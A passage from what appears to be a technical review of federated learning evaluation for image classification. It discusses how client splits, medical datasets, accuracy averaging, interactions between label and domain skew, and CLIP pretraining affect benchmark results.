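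Borazjani, Abdisarabshali and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining non-IID Data in Federated Learning for Computer Vision Tasks*, had earlier proposed clustering embeddings and dividing each cluster among clients with a Dirichlet draw. They mainly had tasks other than classification in mind, such as estimating depth in photographs of rooms, where dividing images by class hardly affected training but dividing them by cluster did. For classification, their clusters coincided with the classes, which they present as a sign that the method includes the label split as a special case. This is a drawback for testing combined shift, because the embedding split then adds nothing to the label split.

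One remedy would be to run k-means within each class and give every client one cluster per class. If the clusters were the same size, clients would have the same class proportions and differ only in P(x|y). A Dirichlet split could then add label skew separately. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so each of ten clients would get about 50 images per class.

### The encoder draws the clusters

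The clustered split depends on which encoder supplies the embeddings. Siomos and colleagues tried 733 configurations with ten clients, and the choice of representation explained 59% to 76% of the variation in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depending on the image set. They chose DINOv2 as the default because it had the best average rank on MMD, so the default favours large measured differences.

The encoder also determines what the clients differ in. Clevr-4 is a set of artificial scenes that can be sorted equally well by shape, texture, colour or number of objects. Siomos and colleagues scored how closely the clusters matched each sorting, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). DINOv2 clusters scored 0.928 for shape and 0.035 for texture. After they removed the ten strongest directions of variation from the embeddings, the scores were 0.186 and 0.428. The colour score stayed below 0.012 throughout.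 With MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, removing five directions raised the colour score from 0.073 to 0.496.

Two teams that both report "a clustered split with ten clients" may therefore have tested different things. The clusters also follow the content of ordinary photographs much more than their lighting, colour or camera angle. Siomos and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence for differences in device, sensor or compression, the differences that separate two hospitals' scanners.

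### Large differences that do little harm

Larger divergence between clients does not always make a test harder. On Food101 with 20 clients, the clustered split diverges more than the Dirichlet split on every measure, with a label divergence of 0.664 against 0.566 and an MMD of 13.8 against 1.06. But compared with random splitting, FedAvg loses 4.05 points under the clustered split and 6.19 under the Dirichlet split.

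Siomos and colleagues give a general explanation of why divergence between clients does not always match difficulty. They argue that difficulty depends on the mutual information I(Z;Y) between the property Z that separates the clients and the class Y, which is how much knowing Z reveals about Y. If one client's photographs are slightly noisier than another's, the noise carries no information about the class, and the model can learn to ignore it, especially if training already includes noisy copies.

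In one Tiny-ImageNet experiment, each client received all images with one value of a single property. Splitting by main object lowered accuracy by 6.95 points, and splitting by time of day lowered it by 2.47. Ranking the five properties by MMD gave the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy. However, the splits by property had four to seven clients, while the random split used for comparison had five.

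Mutual information also links this kind of difficulty to label skew. For two clients of equal size, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their class proportions equals the mutual information between client and class. If the split assigns images by Z alone, this cannot exceed I(Z;Y), so the split creates no label skew when Z is unrelated to the class and can create more as I(Z;Y) grows. Choosing properties with high mutual information therefore makes a test harder partly by adding label skew. Label skew does not explain the Food101 result, where the clustered split has more of it but does less harm.

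### Simulated hospitals

Splitting images by content creates artificial clients whose differences may not resemble those between real institutions. In *FedMedICL*, Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues (2024) come closer to medical settings by forming clients from patient records. Their benchmark combines label imbalance, demographic differences between hospitals and changes over time, which they say earlier evaluations had not considered together.

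| Image set | Images | Classes | Patient attribute | Largest class relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 2 | Age | 9.6 |
| CheXCOVID | CheXpert plus COVID-19 images | 3 | Age | 10.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | 3 | Skin type | 5.4 |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions under a dermatoscope | 7 | Age | 58.3 |
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 3 | Age | 5.2 |
| OL3I | Abdominal CT scans | 2 | Age | 22.1 |

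The table is based on the paper's appendix. The main text lists PAPILA as the dataset split by skin type, but its analysis of PAPILA compares age groups.

The experimenters split each dataset into ten clients, or 50 for the much larger CheXpert. Some clients have an even mix of patient groups, and others have mostly one group. Each client's data arrives in four stages, and the patient mix changes between stages differently at each client. After every stage, the experimenters measure each client's balanced accuracy on local test sets for all stages so far. At the end, they also measure it on a shared test set with the original demographic mix.

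FedAvg with class-balanced batches, which contain each class equally often, performed best on five of the six datasets. More elaborate methods that had done well in earlier benchmarks of a single kind of shift did worse. On the sixth dataset, PAPILA, balancing the patient groups worked better. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that this is because age changes the images more there. The difference in image contrast between older and younger patients was 0.40 standard deviations on PAPILA, 0.14 on HAM10000 and 0.01 on CheXpert.

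Some of this advantage comes from the benchmark's design. Balanced accuracy weights all classes equally, as class-balanced batches do in training. Clients trained for only five batches of ten images between averages, and Alhamoud and colleagues acknowledge that SWAD, one of the losing methods, needs many more steps. On OL3I, the methods, including class balancing, scored around 50%, no better than always predicting the more common class. The contrast figures also suggest that splitting by age creates little domain skew in most of these datasets, so the benchmark mainly tests class imbalance.

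Another experiment changes the class proportions directly. Five simulated hospitals start with no COVID-19 cases. In three of them, the share of COVID-19 patients rises to about 10%, 50% and 90% over the next three stages. In the other two it rises later, to 10% and then 50%. With class balancing, the classifier learned to recognise COVID-19 quickly but forgot other conditions. Replaying stored examples preserved accuracy on the old conditions, but the classifier was slow to recognise the new one. The COVID-19 images come from a separate collection, so class is tied to source, much like the alarm clocks and clipart in Office-Home-LDS. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise that collection's style as well as the disease.

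### Data from real sites

A patient record lists age and skin type, but not everything that makes one hospital's images differ from another's. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tissue slides, where hospitals differ in their patients, stains, slide storage and scanning. Some differences may be unknown, so no simulation can include them all. FLamby instead collects seven medical datasets with natural clients, two of them for image classification.

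- **Fed-ISIC2019** has 23,247 skin images in eight classes, whose shares range from 49% to below 1%. Four hospitals supplied them, but one used three imaging systems over the years, so there are six clients. One client has more than half of the images.
- **Fed-Camelyon16** has 399 breast tissue slides from two Dutch hospitals, with or without tumours. The colours of the slides clearly differ between the hospitals.

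On Fed-ISIC2019, some federated algorithms did better than training at each client alone, but none matched a model trained on the pooled images. On Fed-Camelyon16, collaboration showed no benefit. Results like this are useful because researchers who design their own client split can usually find a setting in which their method helps.

*MORPHFED* (2026) combines real label skew, real domain skew and an unseen client. It classifies blood cells from two centres whose stains look different, and uses 12,992 images from a third hospital, in Barcelona, only for testing. Segmented neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, make up 56.7% of the images at the second centre. At the first centre, they make up 21% of the images of the 11 cell types common to both centres. The paper gives 9.0% for the first centre because it counts all 21,200 images there, of which only 9,283 show the shared types.

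The label divergence between the two centres, calculated from these 11 types, is about 0.16. It is 0.115 for the natural clients of Fed-ISIC2019 and 0.130 for those of FEMNIST. A Dirichlet split would need a β between about 1 and 2 to produce such values, well above the 0.1 that many experiments use. Three datasets are too few to establish what is typical, but they suggest that β = 0.1 is a stress test rather than a realistic model of hospitals.

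Label skew may be large when the clients are phone users. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) introduces two image datasets that group photographs by the person who took them. iNaturalist-User-120k has 120,300 pictures of 1,203 species from 9,275 people, and Landmarks-User-160k has 164,172 pictures of 2,028 landmarks from 1,262 people. The paper measures label skew by summing the absolute differences between a user's class shares and those of the whole population, which gives a number between 0 and 2. The average is 1.83 for iNaturalist-User-120k and 1.94 for Landmarks-User-160k.

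These extreme values partly reflect how few images each person has. A user with 130 pictures, the average in the landmark set, can show at most 130 of the 2,028 landmarks. If the landmarks were equally common, even a random sample of that size would score at least 1.87. FedAvg with server momentum still reached 65.9% on the landmarks, close to the 67.05% from central training.

### No separate dial for each shift

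Natural splits preserve what *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, calls coupled sources of heterogeneity, such as uneven client sizes, missing classes and artefacts of image acquisition. This coupling makes the splits realistic but their results hard to explain. If a method fails on Fed-ISIC2019, the cause could be the imaging system, the mix of diagnoses or the dominance of one client, and the experimenter cannot change one while keeping the others fixed. There is also only one such federation, so experimenters cannot redraw it to see how much of a result is due to chance.

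Curators' choices usually shape "natural" data too. Hsu, Qi and Brown cut the species set to exactly 100 images per class, and they kept only landmark photographers with at least 30 pictures of five or more landmarks. They also divide the species photographs by place instead of by person, which gives partial control over how much clients differ. Smaller map cells produce more clients, from 11 to 3,606, with narrower ranges of species. But smaller cells also leave each client with fewer images, and probably more uniform landscapes, so several differences still change together.

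The review describes a compromise in which developers with access to a live federation fit a mixture of Dirichlet-based models to the class counts of its real clients, then sample simulated clients from that mixture to divide a public image set. This makes the label skew realistic but leaves the images unchanged.

An experimenter can also discard images from real data. In the blood-cell data, for example, one could discard images until both centres have the same class proportions, to see the effect of staining alone. But the first centre has 2,267 smudged cells and the second has nine, so reducing the label skew this way would lose a lot of data. It would also leave the difference in staining between the two laboratories unchanged.

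## What one accuracy figure mixes together

Experimenters usually report one accuracy figure, however they divide the images among clients. That figure depends on both the classifier and the images in the test, so the same model can get very different figures on two tests.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Let w_d be the share of test images that come from domain d, π_d(c) the share of class c within that domain, and r_{d,c} the class recall there. The accuracy is

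A = Σ_d w_d Σ_c π_d(c) r_{d,c}

Only the recalls describe the classifier. The experimenter sets the other two factors, often by accepting whatever mix the image set happens to have.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the cats and 50% of the dogs in photographs. Its accuracy is 0.70 on a test with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 on a test with 90% cats. Now suppose the same classifier recognises 80% of cats and 40% of dogs in sketches, and the sketch test has 90% cats. Its accuracy there is 0.76, so it seems to work better on sketches than on the balanced photographs, although it recognises a smaller share of both animals in sketches.

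The gap between two domains splits into a part due to the class mix and a part due to the images:

A_s − A_p = Σ_c (π_s(c) − π_p(c)) r_{p,c} + Σ_c π_s(c) (r_{s,c} − r_{p,c})

Here s stands for sketches and p for photographs. The first sum is +0.16 and the second is −0.10, and they add up to the observed gap of +0.06. The accuracies 0.70 and 0.76 alone don't determine the two sums.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, turn this split into an upper bound on the error in an unseen domain. The error there is at most the error on the training domains plus two terms:

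Σ_c |π_u(c) − π_t(c)| R_{t,c} + L Σ_c π_u(c) W₁(P_{u,c}, P_{t,c})

The index u stands for the unseen domain and t for the training domains. R_{t,c} is the error on class c in the training domains, W₁ measures how far the features of a class would have to move to match the other domain's, and L limits how fast the loss can change as features move. With photographs as the training domain and sketches as the unseen one, the first term is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24, but the change in class mix actually lowers the error by 0.16. Because the absolute values discard the direction of the change, the bound identifies two sources of error but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Yeom and colleagues then replace the second term with quantities that a training algorithm can reduce, plus the diameter of the feature space. Since W₁ cannot exceed that diameter, this step does not strengthen the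 guarantee.

### Which average answers which question

Suppose the test has 900 photographs, half of them cats, and 100 sketches, 90 of them cats, with the recalls given above.

| Figure | What counts equally | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | Every image | 0.706 | What share of this test set did the model get right? |
| Average over domains | Every domain | 0.730 | How well does it do in a typical domain, given that domain's class mix? |
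| Balanced accuracy | Every class | 0.691 | How well does it recognise a typical class? |
| Average over domain-class pairs | Every class in every domain | 0.650 | How well does it recognise a typical class in a typical domain? |
| Worst domain, plain accuracy | – | 0.700 (photographs) | What is the lowest accuracy that any tested domain gets? |
| Worst domain, balanced accuracy | – | 0.600 (sketches) | The same, without credit for an easy class mix |
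| Spread, plain accuracy | – | 0.030 | How unequal are the domains? |

Which domain is worst depends on which of the two versions is used. Balanced accuracy over the pooled test set still gives more weight to photographs, because most of the images in each class are photographs. The experimenter has to average over domain-class pairs to remove both influences.

These figures are all correct. A hospital network that expects next year's patients to resemble this year's should probably use plain accuracy with its own class mix. The recalls themselves are more useful to a developer who does not know where the model will be deployed.

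Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022) use the domain-class pair as their basic unit in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*. Their training data come from several domains, each with its own uneven class mix, and their test set has the same number of images for every pair. They adapt five image datasets to this task and also group the pairs by number of training images. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ordinary centralised training. Terra Incognita is a set of wildlife pictures from camera traps.

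| Image set | Average | Worst domain | Pairs with over 100 training images | 20–100 | Under 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.1 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 | – |
| Office-Home | 80.7 | 71.3 | 87.8 | 81.0 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 75.3 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 14.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 29.4 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 35.9 | 27.6 |

A model that averages 75.3% on Terra Incognita scores only 14.4% on animals it never saw in the domain being tested. Worst-domain accuracy does not show this failure either. Reporting accuracy separately for class-domain pairs without training images suits federated tests with a low β, which leave many such pairs. These groups can be tiny, though. The published figures for such pairs in Office-Home are all consistent with a test of 20 images in each of three runs, so differences of a few points between methods there mean little.

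Even macro F1 depends on the class mix, because it includes precision, which for dogs is the share of images the classifier labels "dog" that are dogs. In the photograph example, the F1 score for dogs is 0.63 when half the images are dogs and 0.42 when a tenth are, with the same recalls. *Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports both macro F1 and accuracy on iWildCam. GroupDRO does better than ordinary training on accuracy (72.7% against 69.0%) but worse on macro F1 (23.9% against 32.0%).

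### A small spread can hide uniform failure

Several federated learning papers report the spread of accuracy across domains as a measure of fairness. A model that guesses at random among ten classes would score about 10% in every domain, so it would be almost perfectly fair by this measure.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a similar case with pFedDC, their personalised method for adapting the pretrained model CLIP. Each client trains prompts, which are short sets of adjustable inputs to CLIP's two encoders, and keeps some of them private. In the combined test on Office-Caltech, five clients share each domain, with β = 0.1. The table gives the paper's accuracies in per cent, with the spread calculated from its four domain figures.

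| Method | Average | Worst domain | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 9.91 | 7.23 | 3.3 |
| PromptFL | 17.95 | 14.33 | 3.6 |
| Promptprox | 19.39 | 16.97 | 3.2 |
| pFedPrompt | 30.07 | 23.88 | 4.6 |
| FedOTP | 34.13 | 25.54 | 6.2 |
| pFedDC | 37.33 | 27.36 | 6.9 |

The three methods with the lowest average accuracy have the smallest spreads across domains. pFedDC has the largest spread, although it is the most accurate method in every domain. Ranking methods by smallest spread would put Promptprox first. Worst-domain accuracy avoids this problem because a method can improve it only by becoming more accurate in at least one domain.

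### Do style benchmarks keep the class mix fixed?

If the class mix were the same in every domain, the accuracy gap between two domains would reflect only differences in the images. Garg and colleagues consider the mix nearly the same across domains in Office-Home, DomainNet and most similar datasets, but Yang, Wang and Katabi argue that label imbalance is an intrinsic but overlooked problem in the standard benchmarks for unseen domains. Yang, Yao and colleagues partly agree with Garg and colleagues, calling many of these benchmarks "not long-tailed" and creating uneven versions of their own.

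Part of the disagreement is about what counts as label shift. Classes can be imbalanced within each domain yet have the same proportions in every domain. Domains can also differ in size without differing in class mix. In DomainNet126, a 126-class subset of DomainNet, the real-photo domain has several hundred images per class and the painting domain has far fewer. This difference gives photographs more weight in FedAvg and in plain accuracy, but it is label shift only to the extent that class proportions also differ between the domains.

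PACS, a style benchmark, has label shift as well as domain shift. Houses and people make up 43% of its photographs and 6% of its sketches. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 on these two classes and 0.9 on the other five, in both styles, would score 77% on photographs and 88% on sketches. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two class mixes is about 0.10, close to the 0.115 that Siomos and colleagues measured between the natural clients of Fed-ISIC2019. A leave-one-domain-out test on PACS is therefore a mild combined-shift test.

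BoDA, a training method by Yang, Wang and Katabi, pulls features of the same class together across domains, using a penalty weighted to protect rare domain-class pairs. It then retrains the classifier with balanced classes. On unseen domains, BoDA raises average accuracy over five benchmarks from 63.3% to 65.5%, with the largest gain on Terra Incognita, where the imbalance is most severe. CORAL, which aligns features across domains but ignores class sizes, reaches 64.5%, so about half of BoDA's gain could come from alignment alone.

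The same paper tests this more directly with CRT, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer on class-balanced samples, so any change comes from how that layer treats rare classes. On tests balanced over domain-class pairs, CRT changed accuracy by +6.3 points on Terra Incognita, +1.8 on DomainNet, +0.5 on Office-Home, 0.0 on VLCS and −0.8 on PACS. The average gain of 1.6 points comes mostly from Terra Incognita.

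This evidence supports Garg and colleagues on Office-Home and, less firmly, on DomainNet. Yang, Wang and Katabi are right about camera traps. PACS falls in between because its class mix distorts comparisons between domains, but rebalancing the classifier does not help.

### Equalising the class counts

An experimenter can remove the imbalance from the test, the training data, or both.

Sampling the same number of test images from every domain-class pair makes plain accuracy equal to the average of the per-pair accuracies. Computing that average on the full test set serves the same purpose without discarding images. Estimates for rare classes are noisy either way. A recall of 0.5 measured on 20 images has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

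Balancing the test set removes the class mix from the scoring, but not its influence on what the model learned. Yang, Wang and Katabi show this with two digit datasets, MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) and SVHN, using the same balanced test set throughout. A network reached 90.5% accuracy when both domains had balanced classes. When the classes were uneven in the same way in both domains, the network still aligned the features of each digit across domains. When they were uneven in opposite ways, accuracy was lowest and the features of the two domains separated. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the network lowers its training error by telling the domains apart, since the domain then predicts the digit. The alarm clocks tied to clipart in Office-Home-LDS would have a similar effect.

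For the training data, the cleanest remedy is to cut every class-domain pair to the size of the smallest. The smallest pair in PACS is house sketches, with 80 images, so cutting all 28 pairs to that size would keep 2,240 of the 9,991 images. Cutting to equal proportions in each domain instead of equal counts keeps more.

Sampling rare classes more often avoids discarding images but repeats the rare ones. Yang, Yao and colleagues trained a network on uneven data and then fine-tuned it on balanced data. On their uneven version of Office-Home, accuracy was 61.1% without fine-tuning, 63.4% after fine-tuning on data balanced by class, 61.2% by domain and 62.8% by domain-class pair. The pattern was the same on DomainNet. In these tests, at least, class imbalance reduced accuracy more than domain imbalance did.

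Cutting images to create imbalance also shrinks the dataset. The uneven version of Office-Home has 3,280 images, about a fifth of the original, so any drop in accuracy relative to the full set comes from both the label skew and the lack of data.

### Four conditions

To find out whether label skew and domain skew do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest, an experimenter needs four accuracies on the same images: A₀₀ with neither, A₁₀ with label skew only, A₀₁ with domain skew only, and A₁₁ with both. The interaction is

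I = A₁₁ − A₁₀ − A₀₁ + A₀₀

If the accuracies are 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the separate losses are 5 and 10 points and the joint loss is 15, so I = 0. If the last figure is 68%, the joint loss is 22 points, so I = −7 and the skews compound. Many papers report only A₀₁ and A₁₁. The difference between them is the accuracy lost when label skew is added to clients that already differ in style, but it does not show whether the same label skew would have reduced accuracy less among clients with the same style.

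The training set must be the same size in all four conditions and ideally contain the same images. Office-Home-LDS does not allow this comparison as it stands because its label skew comes from discarding images.

1. Choose classes that have enough images in every domain, and cut all domain-class pairs to the same number. Set aside an equal number of test images from each pair.
2. Assign five clients to each domain and divide each class of that domain among them with a Dirichlet split. Record how many images of each class every client receives.
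3. For the condition with both skews, use this split as it is.
4. For label skew only, give every client the same number of images of each class as in step 2, but draw them from all domains.
5. For domain skew only, give every client the same total number of images as in step 2, all from its own domain, with the classes in equal proportions.
6. For neither, keep the client totals and draw from all domains, with the classes in equal proportions.

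The pool, the client sizes and the test set are the same in every condition, and each client has the same class counts in both conditions with label skew. Without step 1, the domain-only clients would inherit label skew from the image set. In PACS, for example, a client with photographs would have many images of people, and a client with sketches would have few.

Whether the skews compound can depend on the scale. Suppose the first three accuracies are again 90%, 85% and 80%, and the fourth is 73%. In percentage points the skews compound, since the separate losses predict 75%. Adding the losses in log-odds instead means multiplying the odds, which are correct answers divided by errors. The odds fall from 9 to 5.67 under one skew and to 4 under the other, so the skews multiply them by about 0.63 and 0.44. Both factors together predict odds of 2.52, or 71.6% accuracy, so 73% is better than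 expected. Neither scale is the true one, so an experimenter should choose one before seeing the results, or report both.

The same four-way comparison applies to shifts between training and test data, and there part of the answer is pure arithmetic. For a fixed classifier,

I = Σ_c (π′(c) − π(c)) (r′_c − r_c)

where π and r are the class mix and recalls of the familiar test and π′ and r′ are those of the shifted one. Let the recalls be 0.9 for cats and 0.5 for dogs in photographs, and 0.9 and 0.3 in sketches.

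| | Half cats, half dogs | 90% cats | 90% dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Moving from balanced photographs to sketches with 90% cats gives an interaction of I = +0.08, and moving to sketches with 90% dogs gives −0.08. The shifts compound when the classes that become more common are the ones that the new style makes harder to classify. If an experimenter draws many class mixes whose average is the original mix, as Garg and colleagues do, these interactions average to zero. Any compounding that remains after averaging must come from how the clients trained, or from a method that adapts to the test images.

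### What the published tables allow

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy under domain skew alone and under domain and label skew together, using the same image sets. On ten classes of DomainNet, adding label skew lowers PromptFL, which averages the clients' prompts, from 92.82% to 13.02%, and pFedDC from 95.40% to 47.80%. We can't attribute these drops to label skew, because the number of clients per domain also rises from one to five. More seriously, CLIP without fine-tuning scores 10.81% in the combined setting, roughly what guessing would give. *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (Ma, Cheng and Xu, 2026) reports 87.68% for CLIP with the same type of image encoder, also on ten DomainNet classes. On Office-Caltech, the corresponding figures are 9.91% and 92.88%. An evaluation error, such as a wrong order of class names, seems likelier than a real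 difference of this size.

Ma, Cheng and Xu propose FedDTL, in which clients train CLIP's image encoder and the server trains its text encoder. Their appendix includes a condition that most papers leave out, which splits each DomainNet domain among three clients with classes spread evenly, so that the number of clients is the same with and without label skew. Every column uses all 15,680 training images, and the test covers all ten classes in each domain. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

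| Method | One client per domain | Three clients, even classes | Three clients, β = 0.1 | Change from splitting | Change from label skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pFedDC | 87.11 | 85.73 | 59.87 | −1.38 | −25.86 |
| pFedMMA | 86.51 | 87.33 | 67.24 | +0.82 | −20.09 |
| PromptFL | 89.77 | 89.03 | 86.99 | −0.74 | −2.04 |
| FedPGP | 89.08 | 89.39 | 87.70 | +0.31 | −1.69 |
| FedMaPLe | 91.94 | 90.37 | 90.51 | −1.57 | +0.14 |
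| FedDTL | 93.38 | 93.58 | 93.47 | +0.20 | −0.11 |

FedMaPLe loses 1.43 points between the first and third columns. The whole loss comes from having more clients, but comparing only those two columns would lead a reader to attribute it to label skew. For pFedDC and pFedMMA, label skew accounts for nearly all of the loss. Both keep part of the model private to each client, and a client that trained mostly on two or three classes then has to recognise all ten.

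The weights in the accuracy formula explain much of that loss. Ma, Cheng and Xu also test nine image sets without domains. They divide half of each set's classes among five clients, and no two clients share a class. pFedMMA scores 98.29% when each client is tested only on its own classes and 31.54% when each is tested on the classes of all five. Either figure alone would misrepresent the method.

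These nine sets have label skew without domain skew, but they cannot fill in the missing half of the interaction because they also differ from DomainNet in other ways. Most have more classes, and they have five clients instead of 18. Going from even classes to β = 0.1 lowers PromptFL's accuracy by 11.47 points and FedPGP's by 22.53 on these sets, against about 2 points each on DomainNet. Because the comparison does not isolate domain skew, this gap does not show that domain skew protects a model from label skew.

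The DomainNet results for individual styles hint at the opposite, that label skew hurts most where the images are least familiar. PromptFL's accuracy on quick drawings, its hardest style, falls from 68.80% with even classes to 66.93%, 63.20% and 59.87% at β = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, while no other style loses more than 1.5 points between the even split and β = 0.1. However, FedMaPLe gains 3 points on quick drawings at β = 0.1. Because the two methods move in opposite directions, these results justify running the experiment but don't establish the effect.

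Two papers on centralised training also cover all four conditions. Yang, Wang and Katabi report results for "neither", with familiar domains and the datasets' own class mixes. They also list the standard results for unseen domains, which serve as "domain only". Yang, Yao and colleagues report results for the other two conditions, which use a strongly uneven training set. All the figures are for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

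| Image set | Neither | Label only | Domain only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 67.6 | −6.9 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 90.4 | 85.5 | 76.3 | −2.5 |
| Office-Home | 80.7 | 61.1 | 66.5 | 52.0 | +5.1 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 44.3 | 40.9 | 33.2 | +6.6 |

Label shift and domain shift compound on two sets and partly overlap on the other two. Even the signs of these interactions are unreliable, because the cells differ in more than the shifts.

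The uneven training sets are much smaller than the originals. The standard benchmark also measures plain accuracy on each domain's own class mix, while the other three columns use balanced tests. This probably explains why VLCS scores higher on unseen domains (77.5%) than on familiar ones (76.3%).

### What would settle the question

The six-step design above would answer it if several teams ran it on more than one image set, with FedAvg and at least one personalised method. Each run needs a fresh Dirichlet draw, shared by all four conditions. The interaction combines four measurements, so its error is larger than the error of any one measurement. If each accuracy varies independently by 1 point between runs, the standard error of I is 2 points for one run and 0.9 for five. Even with five runs, an interaction of less than about 2 points would be indistinguishable from chance. Sharing the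 draw should reduce the error, because an unlucky split lowers accuracy in both conditions with label skew.

Teams should also publish the recall and the number of test images for every domain-class pair, which for Office-Home is a table of 260 rows. Readers could then calculate any average they need, including one weighted by the class mix of their own clinic.

A negative interaction on both scales, across most image sets and draws, would show that the skews compound and that tests of each skew alone are too optimistic. An interaction near zero would mean that researchers can study the two skews separately and add the losses. If the sign changed from one image set to the next, as it does in the patchwork table, it would be more useful to study which classes each style makes harder.

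## What pretrained models do to the tests

The four-way comparison in the previous section can detect an interaction only if the shifts can noticeably lower the classifier's accuracy. Many recent federated experiments start from CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on captioned images, and on the smaller image sets its accuracy drops very little. CLIP's pretraining images probably also included drawings and paintings, which these tests use as unfamiliar styles. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the accuracy comes from pretraining or from training on the clients' data.

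### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a sentence into embeddings of the same length. Training makes each image in a batch more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Federated Prompt Learning for Vision Language Model*).

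The result can sort pictures into classes without any further training. The experimenter writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and CLIP compares the picture with each sentence. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition*, define the probability of class c for image x as

p(c|x) = exp(cos(v, t_c)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, t_j)/τ)

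Here v is the image's embedding, t_c is the embedding of the sentence for class c, cos is their cosine similarity, and τ is a small constant such as 0.01. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28 with "bicycle", 0.25 with "motorbike" and 0.20 with "kettle". Dividing by τ = 0.01 gives 28, 25 and 20, and the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003.

The zero-shot baseline is CLIP's accuracy on the test images without using any of the experiment's training images. The baseline therefore does not depend on how the experimenter divides the training images. In *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation* (2026), zero-shot CLIP scores 82.27%, 82.39% and 82.30% on Office-Home at three levels of label skew. The small differences presumably come from averaging over different clients.

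Most of the results below come from two of the ways clients can build on CLIP. With frozen features, as on Office-Home-LDS, clients train only a small new classifier on the image embeddings. They don't use the text encoder, so the classifier has to learn every class from the clients' images. With prompt learning, clients keep both encoders and train a few vectors that either replace the words "a photo of a" or are added to the image encoder's input. The text prompts still contain the class names, so the model has some information about classes for which a client has no images.

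### The same algorithms with and without CLIP

Ma and colleagues also ran the seven algorithms from their Office-Home-LDS test on PACS and Office-Caltech with domain skew only. Each client held one of the four domains, and the test covered all of them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Algorithm | PACS, without CLIP | PACS, CLIP features | Office-Caltech, without CLIP | Office-Caltech, CLIP features |
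|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.30 | 97.60 | 75.62 | 98.75 |
| SCAFFOLD | 55.25 | 85.50 | 57.75 | 94.54 |
| MOON | 77.93 | 97.99 | 78.51 | 98.70 |
| FedDyn | 78.66 | 97.58 | 75.72 | 98.84 |
| FedOPT | 78.12 | 97.60 | 78.71 | 98.90 |
| FedProto | 83.51 | 97.71 | 83.27 | 98.75 |
| FedNTD | 39.16 | 97.38 | 11.71 | 98.51 |

Without CLIP, the best and worst algorithms on PACS are 44 points apart. With CLIP features, six of the seven are within 0.7 points of each other on PACS and within 0.4 on Office-Caltech. The accuracies for Office-Caltech's DSLR domain are consistent with a test set of 48 images, so one misclassified image there changes the four-domain average by 0.5 points. The test can no longer rank these six algorithms. Ma and colleagues call the two datasets "less challenging" for this reason and offer the results as a reference for other researchers.

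The paper does not specify the network used for the results without CLIP, so part of the gain may come from CLIP using a larger or better network rather than from pretraining.

CLIP also changes which domain is hardest. Without CLIP, FedAvg did best on the PACS sketches (89.40%) and worst on art paintings (64.19%). With CLIP, it did worst on sketches (93.64%) and best on photographs (99.40%). Sketches are the largest PACS domain, which probably helps a network that learns mainly from the clients' images more than one pretrained on web data.

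Pretraining does not make every image set easy. With CLIP, FedAvg's accuracy on Digits rose from 58.09% to only 76.60%, and was 56.36% on the photographed house numbers. SCAFFOLD was slightly more accurate without CLIP (77.39%) than with it (76.93%), mostly because its accuracy on synthetic digits was 22 points higher without CLIP.

PACS and Office-Caltech remain easy for pretrained models even with label skew added. Luo and colleagues trained text prompts on versions of both sets with uneven classes, and FedAvg still reached 96.72% on PACS-LDS and 97.27% on Office-Caltech-LDS. The seven algorithms they tested were within 0.7 points of each other on both sets. An experiment on these sets would therefore find almost no interaction between label skew and domain skew, even if one exists for less accurate models. Office-Home leaves more room for improvement. With domain skew only, FedAvg with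 learned prompts scored 85.01%, and the method of Luo and colleagues raised it to 89.61%.

### How much the clients add

Wang and colleagues give the zero-shot baseline next to every result. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 and two clients per domain. On Office-Home, zero-shot CLIP averaged 82.32%. With label skew at β = 0.5, text prompts reached 87.39%, image prompts 86.62%, and both together 88.09%.

The clients' training added 5.77 points to CLIP's accuracy of about 82%, removing about a third of its errors. The clients' images helped most with styles that CLIP handled badly. More than half of the gain came from Clipart, where accuracy rose from 66.17% to 78.19%. On DomainNet, the two kinds of prompt together raised average accuracy from 73.66% to 80.86%, and 60% of that gain came from quick drawings, where accuracy rose from 28.11% to 53.98%.

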